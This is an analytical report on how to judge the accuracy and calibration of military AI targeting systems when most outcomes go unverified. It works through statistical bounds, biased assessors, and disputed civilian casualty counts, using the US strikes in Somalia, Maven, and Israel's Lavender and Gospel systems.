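Suppose a system has made 1,000 recommendations, all with a score of 90%. Investigators have verified 300 of them and found that 270 were right. The overall precision is

precision = v × p₁ + (1 − v) × p₀

where v is the share verified, p₁ the precision among verified cases and p₀ the precision among the others. Here v is 0.3 and p₁ is 0.9, but p₀ is unknown. If none of the 700 unverified recommendations was right, the precision is 270 out of 1,000, or 27%. If all of them were, it is 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. These are the bounds, the lowest and highest values that the data allow.

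The score of 90% might therefore be perfectly calibrated or as much as 63 points too high. The bounds are 70 points apart because nobody verified 70% of the cases. Unlike sampling error, this gap does not shrink as the number of cases grows, and it would be just as wide for a million recommendations if investigators verified only 30% of them. Mansouri recommends reporting the gap and the sampling error separately.

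Bounds become narrower if one is willing to limit the difference between verified and unverified cases. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, give a general method for doing this, which covers precision, calibration and many other measures. Suppose the unverified recommendations are at most 15 points worse than the verified ones, and no better. Then p₀ lies between 75% and 90%, and the results are:

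- lowest: 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 79.5%
- highest: 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 90%

The assumption alone has narrowed the range from 70 points to 10.5, and the investigators have not examined any more cases.

Mansouri instead states the limit in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The verified cases have odds of 9 to 1. If the odds for unverified cases are between half and twice that, p₀ lies between about 82% and 95%, and the overall precision between about 84% and 93%. Allowing the unverified cases to be 15 points worse allows their odds to be as low as a third of the verified cases' odds, since 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1.

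An analyst can also work backwards from a conclusion and calculate how bad the hidden cases would have to be to overturn it. Rambachan and colleagues call this the breakdown level. If a commander requires an overall precision of at least 80%, the system passes as long as the unverified cases are no more than about 14 points worse than the verified ones. The commander can then ask people who know the cases whether the difference could be larger than that. Rambachan and colleagues did a similar analysis of personal loans at an Australian bank. Ignoring hidden differences would suggest that a credit score was more accurate for richer applicants than for poorer ones, and they calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for that gap to disappear.

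### What could justify a limit?

A limit of 15 points has no authority of its own. Rambachan and colleagues describe three ways in which a researcher might defend one.

The simplest approach is to judge how much the two groups could plausibly differ. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, tested a risk tool under several assumptions about how far detained defendants would differ from released ones. In the targeting example, assuming that unverified cases are no better than verified ones would be sensible if officers mostly rejected weak identifications. But officers also reject sound identifications because an attack would kill too many civilians. And if investigators mainly visit sites where somebody has alleged a mistake, the verified cases will be worse than the rest. Either could put the true precision above the supposed maximum of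 90%.

A force could also use a proxy, a related fact that is available for every case. Lenders can't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a mortgage, but they can see whether that person defaulted on a credit card. A force might check whether a person it declined to attack later appeared in intercepted orders. Suppose this proxy agrees with the investigators in 90% of verified cases and classes 80% of the unverified people as combatants. If it is equally reliable for the unverified people, it misclassifies 10% of them, so the true share of combatants among them is between 70% and 90%, and the overall precision is between 76% and 90%.

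Testing calibration with a proxy depends on the proxy being as reliable for unverified cases as for verified ones, which nobody can check directly. Targeting carries a further risk. If the software based its score on intercepted calls, later calls from the same phone may repeat its mistake. A civilian who bought a fighter's old handset could look suspicious both in the original score and in the later calls.

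The most promising approach uses differences in how readily officers approve recommendations. Suppose a headquarters randomly assigns 1,000 recommendations with a score of 90% to each of two officers, and investigators verify every strike. The stricter officer approves 500, of which 480 hit valid targets. The 500 rejected recommendations could all be invalid or all valid, so between 48% and 98% of the whole batch is valid. The more lenient officer approves 900, of which 760 hit valid targets, so the range for that batch is 76% to 86%. Random assignment makes the two batches alike apart from chance, so the narrower range applies to both. The score must therefore be at least 4 points too high, even though 96% of the stricter officer's strikes hit valid targets.

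The contraction method of Lakkaraju and colleagues also relies on differences between decision-makers. It compares an algorithm with stricter judges by using the decisions of lenient judges, whose cases have the fewest hidden outcomes. Chen and colleagues show that such differences can sometimes yield an exact answer instead of a range. This requires, roughly, that how much decision-makers differ on a case is unrelated to its likely outcome, an assumption Chen and colleagues call overly strong. Even the range requires cases to be assigned to decision-makers almost at random, which does not happen in a headquarters that sends difficult cases to senior officers or divides the work by region.

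Recovering some of the missing outcomes reduces the need for assumptions. In the example without any limit, verifying any additional case narrows the range by a tenth of a point. Under more detailed assumptions, some cases narrow it more than others. Mansouri hid known loan repayments and then recovered about 16% of them, prioritizing those that would remove the most ambiguity about large prediction errors. This removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, while choosing at random removed 16%. But randomly chosen cases can represent all the unverified ones.

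### Assessors who have seen the recommendation

Everything so far has assumed that the verified outcomes are correct, which is doubtful if the assessors already know what the software recommended. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right. The assessors confirm all 80 and also 10 of the 20 that are wrong, because the files describe the dead men as commanders and the assessors can find nothing that contradicts this. The measured precision is then 90%, although the true precision is 80%.

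In general, if assessors confirm every correct case and a share e of the wrong ones, then

measured precision = true precision + (1 − true precision) × e.

If nobody knows e, a measured precision of 90% is compatible with any true precision from 0% to 90%, and assessing more cases in the same way would not narrow that range. The error also affects the bounds. If half of the wrong cases among the 300 in the earlier example were confirmed in this way, only 240 were right, not 270. With the same 15-point limit, the range for overall precision falls from 79.5–90% to 69.5–80%.

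Contamination can even make a miscalibrated system look calibrated. Suppose a system scores some recommendations at 95% and others at 85%, when 80% of each group are correct. The scores are too high and do not distinguish better recommendations from worse ones. But the assessors see the scores and are more easily persuaded by high ones. They confirm all the correct recommendations, along with three quarters of the wrong ones scored at 95% and one quarter of the wrong ones scored at 85%. The measured shares are then 95% and 85%, so the reliability diagram shows perfect calibration.

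*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found this effect in an experiment on text labelling. People labelled quotations using a list of 20 categories, either unaided or by reviewing a language model's suggestions. A label counted if at least three of five people chose it. The models' measured performance was significantly higher when the reviewed labels were used as the ground truth than when the unaided labels were. Having several people review each quotation did not remove the bias. However, the categories were subjective, so people had more room to adopt a suggestion than they would when checking a fact. Whether a man in a destroyed house was a fighter is a fact, but the evidence left behind may be just as open to interpretation as the quotations were.

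The obvious precaution is to hide the recommendation and the score from the assessors. This is harder after a strike than in a laboratory, because assessors can tell from the crater that somebody considered the place a target. Hiding the score also doesn't help if the assessors rely on the same intercepted call that misled the software, because they would then repeat the software's error.

### Expert judgement in place of outcomes

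When an outcome can't be observed, one can ask experts what it probably was. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined this approach in patients who were unresponsive after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up, so a wrong prediction can appear correct.

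Of the 2,497 patients in the study, 1,068 had a usable outcome, and 726 of these recovered. The other 1,429 had no usable outcome, 867 because life support had been withdrawn and 562 because organ failure or another cardiac arrest had intervened. Three to five experts independently read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven bands, from no chance to more than 50%, and most of their answers were at or below 1%.

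Shen and colleagues then compared models trained only on known outcomes with models trained on both known outcomes and the experts' estimates. They measured discrimination as the probability that a model ranks a patient who recovered above one who did not.

| Model | Discrimination, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
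| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models discriminate almost equally well, but they give very different probabilities. The model that learned only from known outcomes gave patients with unknown outcomes a far better chance of recovery than the experts did. The model that followed the experts most closely was badly wrong about patients whose outcomes were known. Its Brier score for those patients was 0.407, much worse than the 0.218 that results from giving each of them a 68% chance of recovery.

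The study cannot show which model is right about the patients whose outcomes are unknown. The first model may be too optimistic because two thirds of the patients it was trained on recovered, while the experts may be too pessimistic because they belong to the profession whose expectations led to the withdrawal of treatment. Shen and colleagues say that agreement with the experts should not be mistaken for the true probability, and note that all the patients came from a single hospital centre. They also criticise the older practice of recording everyone who died after treatment was withdrawn as unable to recover. Models trained on such records largely learned to predict when doctors stop treatment. Similarly, a force that recorded everyone it killed as a combatant would train its software to predict which strikes it would approve.

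De-Arteaga and colleagues use experts more sparingly, accepting their judgement only in cases where the experts nearly always agree. They tested this on records from a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, using the first call about each of 47,305 children. The outcome was known only if a call worker had referred the case for investigation. Filling in the missing outcomes made little difference to measured performance on the real data. They then altered the data so that the workers' confident rejections were correct by construction. A model trained only on known outcomes did badly on those cases, and testing it only on known outcomes did not reveal the problem.

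The method assumes that agreement is a sign of correctness, but De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that it may instead reflect shared misconceptions or biases. In targeting, officers may also agree for reasons unrelated to whether the target was correctly identified. For example, they may all refuse to strike a command post beneath an apartment block out of concern for the residents. Recording these refusals as false identifications would make an accurate score look too high.

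The comparison between hospital and battlefield is imperfect in several ways. An estimate may be the best anyone can get of whether a patient would have recovered, because the recovery never happened. But whether a person was a combatant was already a fact before the strike, and an investigator may still find a witness or document that proves it. Expert opinion is therefore a poorer substitute for the answer in the military case.

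The experts also differ in how much feedback they get and how independently they can judge. Doctors who treat comatose patients regularly see some of them wake up, which gives them a chance to correct their expectations, while targeting analysts may go through a whole war without learning which of their identifications were wrong. The hospital experts worked independently from anonymized patient summaries. After a strike, the people with access to the intelligence usually belong to the force that carried it out, and they may be judging their own commander's decision.

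## Disputed records of who was hit

When the people with access to the intelligence belong to the force that carried out a strike, their findings can be checked against an outside count. In Somalia, where US forces have attacked the Islamist group al-Shabaab since 2007, this comparison covers nearly two decades. The military's findings come from US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs most of these operations. The outside count is *US Forces in Somalia*, a running tally kept by Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm. The two differ so widely that the choice of which to use as the reference standard largely determines the result of a calibration check.

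### How the US military assesses a strike

AFRICOM makes a first estimate of who died, often within a day, and reviews it if somebody alleges civilian harm. According to AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command Civilian Casualty Assessment Quarterly Report; 4th quarter, FY2020*, reviewers use intelligence, press and social media reports, and information from the public, non-governmental organisations and Somali leaders. The Defense Post reports that they call an allegation "substantiated" if US operations more likely than not killed or injured civilians. "Unsubstantiated" means they lack enough information to confirm the allegation, and AFRICOM accepts that harm may still have occurred. Many of these cases are therefore missing outcomes, and counting them as strikes without civilian harm would assume the result most favourable to the force. In some cases, though, AFRICOM states with high confidence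 that no civilian was harmed.

This process tends to miss civilian deaths, partly because reviewers rarely speak to the people who saw the strike. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* describes a study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School of 37 casualty reports that AFRICOM evaluated between 2016 and 2019. The researchers found that the command had interviewed no civilian witnesses. A spokesman replied that the command could not reach al-Shabaab's strongholds and had other ways of assessing allegations. These include surveillance footage and intercepted signals, and reviewers who rely on them may repeat the mistake that led to the strike.

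Analysts misread the video of a strike near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Civilian Harm* (2023), a US team watched live drone footage of people getting into a pickup truck and logged them as adult males. After the first missile, the team fired again at what it took to be one survivor running away. It was Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, with her four-year-old daughter, Mariam. AFRICOM announced the next day that it had killed five terrorists and no civilians. A military investigator soon established that a woman and a child had died, but the finding stayed secret until 2019, which officials blamed on a "reporting error". In 2025, prompted by civil society groups, the command concluded that a third civilian had probably died, according to AFRICOM's *U.S. Africa Command Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report* (2025).

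The definition of a civilian can also hide errors. Under AFRICOM's 2020 definitions, everyone in its area is a protected civilian unless positively identified as a legitimate military target. But the force has normally made that identification before it fires, so an intended target is already classed as a combatant when the review begins. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who commanded US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept that all men of military age counted as legitimate targets if observers saw them with suspected al-Shabaab members in places that the US classified as supportive of the group. If software recommended a man as a target because he was seen with suspected members, reviewers using the same test would confirm the recommendation even if it was wrong.

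### How Airwars compiles its count

Airwars uses local and international news, social media posts, photographs, video, official statements and internal military documents obtained by journalists. It gives each incident a minimum and maximum number of deaths and a grade. An incident is "confirmed" if a belligerent has accepted responsibility, and "fair" if two or more credible sources report harm and US forces were, or probably were, active nearby. It is "weak" if only one source reports it and "contested" if sources disagree about who was responsible. Airwars discounts an incident if the dead were combatants or another party was probably to blame.

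This method can err in either direction. A neighbour may not know, or may not dare to say, that a dead man belonged to al-Shabaab. Several outlets may repeat one false report, which looks like independent confirmation. It can also be hard to tell who carried out a strike, because the CIA neither confirms nor denies its attacks and Somalia has other military partners, such as Turkey. On the other hand, al-Shabaab forbids smartphones in its territory and makes the local phone company suspend service, so outsiders may never learn of some deaths.

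Other outside investigators have reached very different totals. An Amnesty International investigator told Democracy Now! that the group had examined five strikes from 2017 and 2018, using interviews, satellite images and conversations with doctors, and found that they had killed 14 civilians. AFRICOM rejected the finding and maintained that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. The research institute New America counted between two and 18 civilian casualties from 2017 to October 2019, as cited in Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019). Airwars documented at least 79 civilian deaths over a similar period, the two years from December 2017.

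### Five deaths or at least 91

Airwars' page reports that US forces had confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars itself estimated 91 to 167. The page is undated, but its counter of the campaign's length implies a date of about December 2025. The five deaths appear to be the mother and child at El Buur, two people in February 2019 and one in February 2020. The third El Buur death, which AFRICOM acknowledged in August 2025, would bring the confirmed total to six.

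Airwars also lists 302 actions that US forces have declared, so one can calculate a rough rate of civilian harm under different standards of evidence.

| Incidents included | Incidents | Civilian deaths | Share of 302 declared actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by US forces | 5 | 5 | 1.7% |
| Confirmed or fair | 37 | 91–167 | 12.3% |
| Confirmed, fair or weak | 62 | 180–265 | 20.5% |
| All except discounted | 85 | 233–387 | 28.1% |

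The percentages are approximate because some of Airwars' incidents involve actions that US forces never declared, but the rate in the second row is still about seven times the rate in the first. Suppose that software had recommended every target with a score of 95%, and that each incident of civilian harm meant a wrong recommendation. On the US figures, about 98% of the recommendations would be right and the score would be 3 points too low. On Airwars' confirmed and fair incidents, about 88% would be right and the score would be 7 points too high. An armed force could conclude from the first result that its officers should trust the software more, and from the second that they should trust it less.

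The official rate for a given period can also change later. AFRICOM's first quarterly review covered 91 strikes in Somalia and Libya between February 2019 and March 2020. The command had received allegations about 27 incidents and substantiated one of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Review Confirms Civilians Killed in 2019 Somalia Airstrike*. That is a rate of 1.1%. The rate would be 29.7% if all 27 allegations were true and each concerned a different strike. Within six months AFRICOM had substantiated two more incidents from the same period, which tripled the official rate to 3.3%. None of these rates includes strikes that harmed civilians but went unreported.

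Later strikes will be harder to compare. AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, DeCamp reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026), although it had acknowledged 106 strikes in 2026 by early December. DeCamp's *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (2026) cites a finding by *The Guardian* that strikes on the town of Jamaame in November 2025 killed 12 civilians, eight of them children. That is more than twice as many deaths as US forces had confirmed for the whole campaign. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the Pentagon's report on 2025 listed three Somali cases as still under investigation.

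### The military's case against outside counts

AFRICOM mainly argues that it has intelligence outsiders cannot see, but it also says that some allegations come from al-Shabaab sympathisers. In May 2020, for example, online reports claimed that a strike had injured a mother and her children at home. AFRICOM replied that it had hit two al-Shabaab members in a known compound, that no civilians had been visible nearby, and that somebody had manipulated at least some of the photographs. Another allegation two months later included a photograph that had first appeared in 2015. General Stephen Townsend, who later led AFRICOM, wrote in 2017 that Airwars' claims about the war in Iraq and Syria were often unsupported by fact and strengthened Islamic State's hold on civilians.

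Airwars' director at the time, Chris Woods, replied that the US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria had by then admitted more than 1,300 civilian deaths. He attributed these admissions to pressure from Airwars and others. AFRICOM's confident denials have also proved wrong. After a strike on the town of Jilib in February 2020, it announced that it had killed one terrorist and no civilians. According to the incident file in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, a journalist had told an AFRICOM officer hours earlier that relatives were among the casualties. In July, AFRICOM accepted that the strike had killed one civilian and injured three. Internal documents reported by The Intercept (2019) also show that AFRICOM had judged two of the 14 allegations it tracked in 2018 to be credible without telling the public.

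The military and Airwars can nearly agree when the military examines a case thoroughly. In 2026 the Pentagon accepted that a strike on Yemen's Ras Isa port had killed 80 civilians, where Airwars had counted at least 84. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (Airwars, 2026) reports that the official figure for a strike in Sanaa was five, higher than Airwars' three to four. Airwars had referred both cases to the military, so the official figures do not independently confirm its counts. For the whole 2025 campaign in Yemen, the Pentagon accepted 153 deaths in three incidents, while Airwars counted at least 224 in at least 30. The Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents in February 2026 (Al-Monitor, 2026). Much of the remaining gap may therefore come from incidents the military has not resolved.

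The argument from secret intelligence is strongest for adult men. A family can identify its dead, but it may not be able to prove that a son had no role in al-Shabaab, and intercepted calls might reveal one. Such calls can do little to show that a child reported killed is still alive. In Somalia, Airwars' estimate from confirmed and fair incidents includes 25 to 28 children and 14 to 15 women. These alone are about eight times the five deaths that US forces had confirmed, so disagreement over which men were fighters cannot explain the whole difference.

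### Civilian deaths and wrong targets

Even a complete count of civilian deaths would be a poor measure of how often recommendations are wrong. A force can hit the right target and kill bystanders, or hit the wrong one with no recorded civilian deaths.

| | Civilian deaths recorded | No civilian deaths recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Right target | February 2019: a strike killed two intended al-Shabaab targets and two civilians | A strike kills only the intended combatant |
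| Wrong target | El Buur, second missile: the team took a woman and child for a fleeing man | September 2016: a strike in Somalia killed up to 22 friendly forces |

Stars and Stripes (2020) reported the February 2019 case. The 2016 strike, which Shabibi mentions in *Maven's dawn* (2026), was a grave error, but a count of civilian deaths would omit it entirely. The El Buur strike was wrongly counted for a year as having killed no civilians, because AFRICOM had announced that none had died.

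The relation between the two rates is

harm rate = p × c + (1 − p) × w

where p is precision, c the share of strikes on correct targets that lead to recorded civilian deaths, and w the same share for strikes on wrong targets. If p is 90%, c is 10% and w is 40%, the harm rate is 13%. If the force then switches to smaller bombs and c falls to 5%, the harm rate drops to 8.5%, although one recommendation in ten is still wrong. Without knowing c and w, nobody can work back from the harm rate to the precision.

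Somali officials said the truck targeted by the first El Buur missile carried seven people, among them al-Shabaab's local police chief, one of its tax collectors, a poet associated with the group and a student going home for the holidays. A reviewer may judge the truck a valid target but reach different conclusions about each passenger, and some of those conclusions would be disputed. The tax collector's status depends partly on how one applies the law, so better evidence about what he did might not end the disagreement.

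### Somalia before and after Maven

The US military brought Maven's image-recognition software to Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, analyzes the strikes before and after that date. The table gives its main figures as reported by the website Bot Mutiny in *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

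| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

These counts seem to rest on weaker evidence than the estimate of 91 to 167. The two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than the minimum of 91 that Airwars gave for 2007 to 2025 from confirmed and fair incidents. The analysis must therefore include weaker allegations or use figures that Airwars has since revised.

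Most of the increase reflects the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore reflect the larger number of strikes, and 19 reflect the higher rate per strike. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could also be chance. If the shares were 9 of 64 and 31 of 153, a difference at least that large would occur more than a quarter of the time with no change in the underlying risk.

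The rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US forces could generally target suspected al-Shabaab members before then only if they posed a threat to the United States, but the new directive allowed attacks on anyone deemed a member. Officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes. An intelligence source told The Intercept that commanders in the task force responsible for drone attacks competed for high body counts in 2017 and 2018. Any of these factors could have made strikes both more frequent and riskier.

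The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the old and new rules. Comparing only April to November 2017 with the period after Maven would better separate the effects of the two changes, but it would leave few strikes in the first group. A stronger test would compare strikes that used the software with similar strikes from the same months that did not. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used the software, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

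Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. These figures support that conclusion, since deaths and deaths per strike both rose, but they do not show that the software increased harm. If the looser rules alone would have led to civilian harm in one strike out of four, a recorded rate of one in five would mean that something, possibly the software, had reduced it. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians. Supporting that claim would also require knowing how much harm would have occurred under the same rules without the software, which these figures do not show.

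The software could also have led to more deaths without making more mistakes per strike. Bot Mutiny reports from the analysis that the rise in tempo is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets and speeding up attacks. If Maven enabled some of the additional strikes, it contributed to the deaths they caused, even if its recommendations were as accurate as the earlier analysts'. An inquiry into total harm would have to count those deaths, but they would not show that the software's scores were too high.

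### The Barisha strike

Public reports describe Maven's role in a strike in Syria in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha, and most US surveillance was trained on the compound. About 300 metres away, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. The ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat, who later told the US broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press.

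The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. The case would therefore count as a correct strike according to the military's finding, an error according to the survivor's account, and an unknown for anyone waiting for the results of the second review.

If Manson's account is right, the observers might not have noticed the vehicle without the software. But the public accounts do not give the label or confidence score that Maven attached to it. If the label was "vehicle", it was correct, and the error, if there was one, lay in the commander's decision to treat the people inside as a threat. If Maven marked the vehicle as hostile, the deaths would count against Maven's calibration. Even with a published finding that the three men were civilians, outsiders could not tell which of these happened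 unless the Pentagon also released what the software had displayed.

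## Accuracy figures reported for systems in use

Armed forces have published very little about how often their targeting software is right. Most figures come from anonymous officers, exercises or officials' remarks, and people often repeat them without the details needed to interpret them. Those details are what counted as correct, which cases the checkers sampled, what reference standard they used, what conditions the system was working under and who reported the result.

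### The 90% figure for Lavender

The most widely quoted figure concerns Lavender, Israeli software that reportedly rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, cites six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. They said the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for other people who shared them. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

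About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence personnel checked a sample of the people Lavender had selected and found that it was right about 90% of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the reasons or the raw intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

| Question | Reported answer | What remains unclear |
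|---|---|---|
| What counted as correct? | Affiliation with Hamas | Whether police, civil defence workers and former members counted |
| Which sample? | Several hundred people, picked at random from those Lavender had selected | The exact number and their ratings |
| Which reference standard? | A manual check by intelligence personnel | What evidence they used, and whether they saw the ratings |
| Under what conditions? | About two weeks into the war | The rating a person then needed to be selected |
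| Who reported it? | Unnamed officers, through journalists | Whether the army's own records agree |

Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts. If the accounts are accurate, the 90% figure estimates precision, because the checkers drew their sample from people the system had already selected. It doesn't measure how many militants the system missed.

### What a few hundred cases could establish

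Random selection is a strength of the reported check. If the sample contained 300 people and 270 were correctly marked, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 93%. A true precision of 80% would then be very unlikely for that list, using the same definition and checkers. If that range applied to all 37,000 people, the system would have wrongly marked about 2,600 to 5,100 of them.

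But the 90% rate probably did not apply to everyone marked. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that the number of people marked changed constantly with the threshold, and that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower ratings. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 people, 90% of them correctly marked, and the army then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, only 60% of them correctly marked. Overall precision would fall to 76%, with 8,800 people wrongly marked. The checkers would have needed a new sample after every change of threshold to keep the 90% figure current.

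The meaning of "affiliation" could matter just as much. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If 30 of the 270 people in the example were police officers or civil defence workers with no military role, only 240 of the 300, or 80%, belonged to the military wing. The senior officer described the 10% not counted as affiliated as people who were not in the military wing at all, but the sample reportedly measured affiliation with Hamas, which is broader.

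The reference standard was also weak if the checkers relied on the same intercepts and phone records as the software. If they marked half of its mistakes as correct, a measured precision of 90% would mean a true precision of 80%. A likely example of such a mistake comes from the senior officer, who said most of Lavender's errors arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, whom the army then bombed at home. If the checkers asked only whether the phone's named owner belonged to Hamas, they would have marked these cases as correct.

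The risk of error was probably much higher for some groups than the average suggests. The sources listed police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. A sample of 300 might contain only a few people from each group, too few to measure their error rates.

Even a perfect check of this kind would not establish calibration, because a single percentage for the whole list does not show how often people with each rating were correctly identified. Suppose the sample contained 100 people rated 95, 100 rated 85 and 100 rated 75, and 90 in each group were correct. The overall precision would be 90%, but the ratings would be too high for the first group and too low for the other two, and would not indicate who was more likely to be a militant. The checkers could have discovered this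 by recording the results separately for each rating. With 100 cases per rating, each result would still be uncertain by about 6 points either way.

### Conflicting accounts of human review

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a response to The Guardian, denying that they use AI to identify members of terrorist organisations or to predict who might be one. They described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF do not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

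A 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, is hard to reconcile with the claim that no system makes such predictions. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage, the officer described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He said the army had used the system in Gaza in May 2021 and stressed that people made the final decisions.

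Later reporting suggests that both the score and the database existed. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, cites three people who said Lavender gave each person a score. Frequently changing address or phone number, or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, could raise the score. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes Lavender as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. If Lavender was only a database, there would be no score to calibrate, but one could still measure how many of the people listed were militants.

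These investigations also complicate the claim that officers spent 20 seconds on each target. Dwoskin reports that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet recommendations from Lavender and the Gospel, a system for finding buildings and other sites. The army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but required only one from the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the predictions.

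Kingsley's sources likewise said that practices differed between units. Some officers confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

On this evidence, the 20-second check was probably done in some places but not everywhere. It could catch a woman whom the software had wrongly marked, but not a civilian man. Approval after such a check is therefore almost no evidence that a recommendation was correct, whereas approval based on an overheard conversation about military duties might be strong evidence. Records that list both kinds of approval only as "approved" would not show this difference.

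The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine also disagreed about how long the army used the lists. One said the army stopped bombing junior militants on a large scale after a week or two. Others said Lavender's lists did not receive general approval until about two weeks in, and that the army expanded them later. The number of strikes the 90% figure could apply to depends on which account is right.

The film *NAZA* (2026), which Abraham made with Rachel Szor, adds testimony but no independent check of the 90% figure. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that it draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel and on earlier investigative reporting. Kampmark (2026), in *The language of extermination*, quotes an IDF document that calls the film's account of the targeting process distorted and misleading. Zlochin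 (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. The IDF could settle much of this argument by releasing the protocol and results of the sample check, with names removed.

### The Gospel's output

Public figures for the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, measure how many targets it produces, not how many are correct. The system combines estimates from hundreds of algorithms and recommends the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. One algorithm searches satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging. An analyst vets each recommendation before a senior officer adds it to the target bank, the army's store of approved targets.

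Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel arrived, and that the system then generated 100 a day. In November 2023, the IDF announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. A week later it put the total at 15,000 in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014, according to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. These figures count targets, and would be the same whether a tenth or half of the targets were wrong.

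Dwoskin reports that an internal IDF audit found a language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been. An audit also found that some Arabic-language systems failed to recognize important slang. For example, one person said the software could not distinguish Hamas operatives' use of "watermelon" as a code word for a bomb from talk about the fruit. These audits covered individual components, so they do not give an error rate for the Gospel's recommendations.

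Senior commanders did not learn whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, and one former official doubted that the people preparing the reports always knew. Unless someone recorded each target's origin elsewhere, nobody could later tell the software's mistakes from the analysts'.

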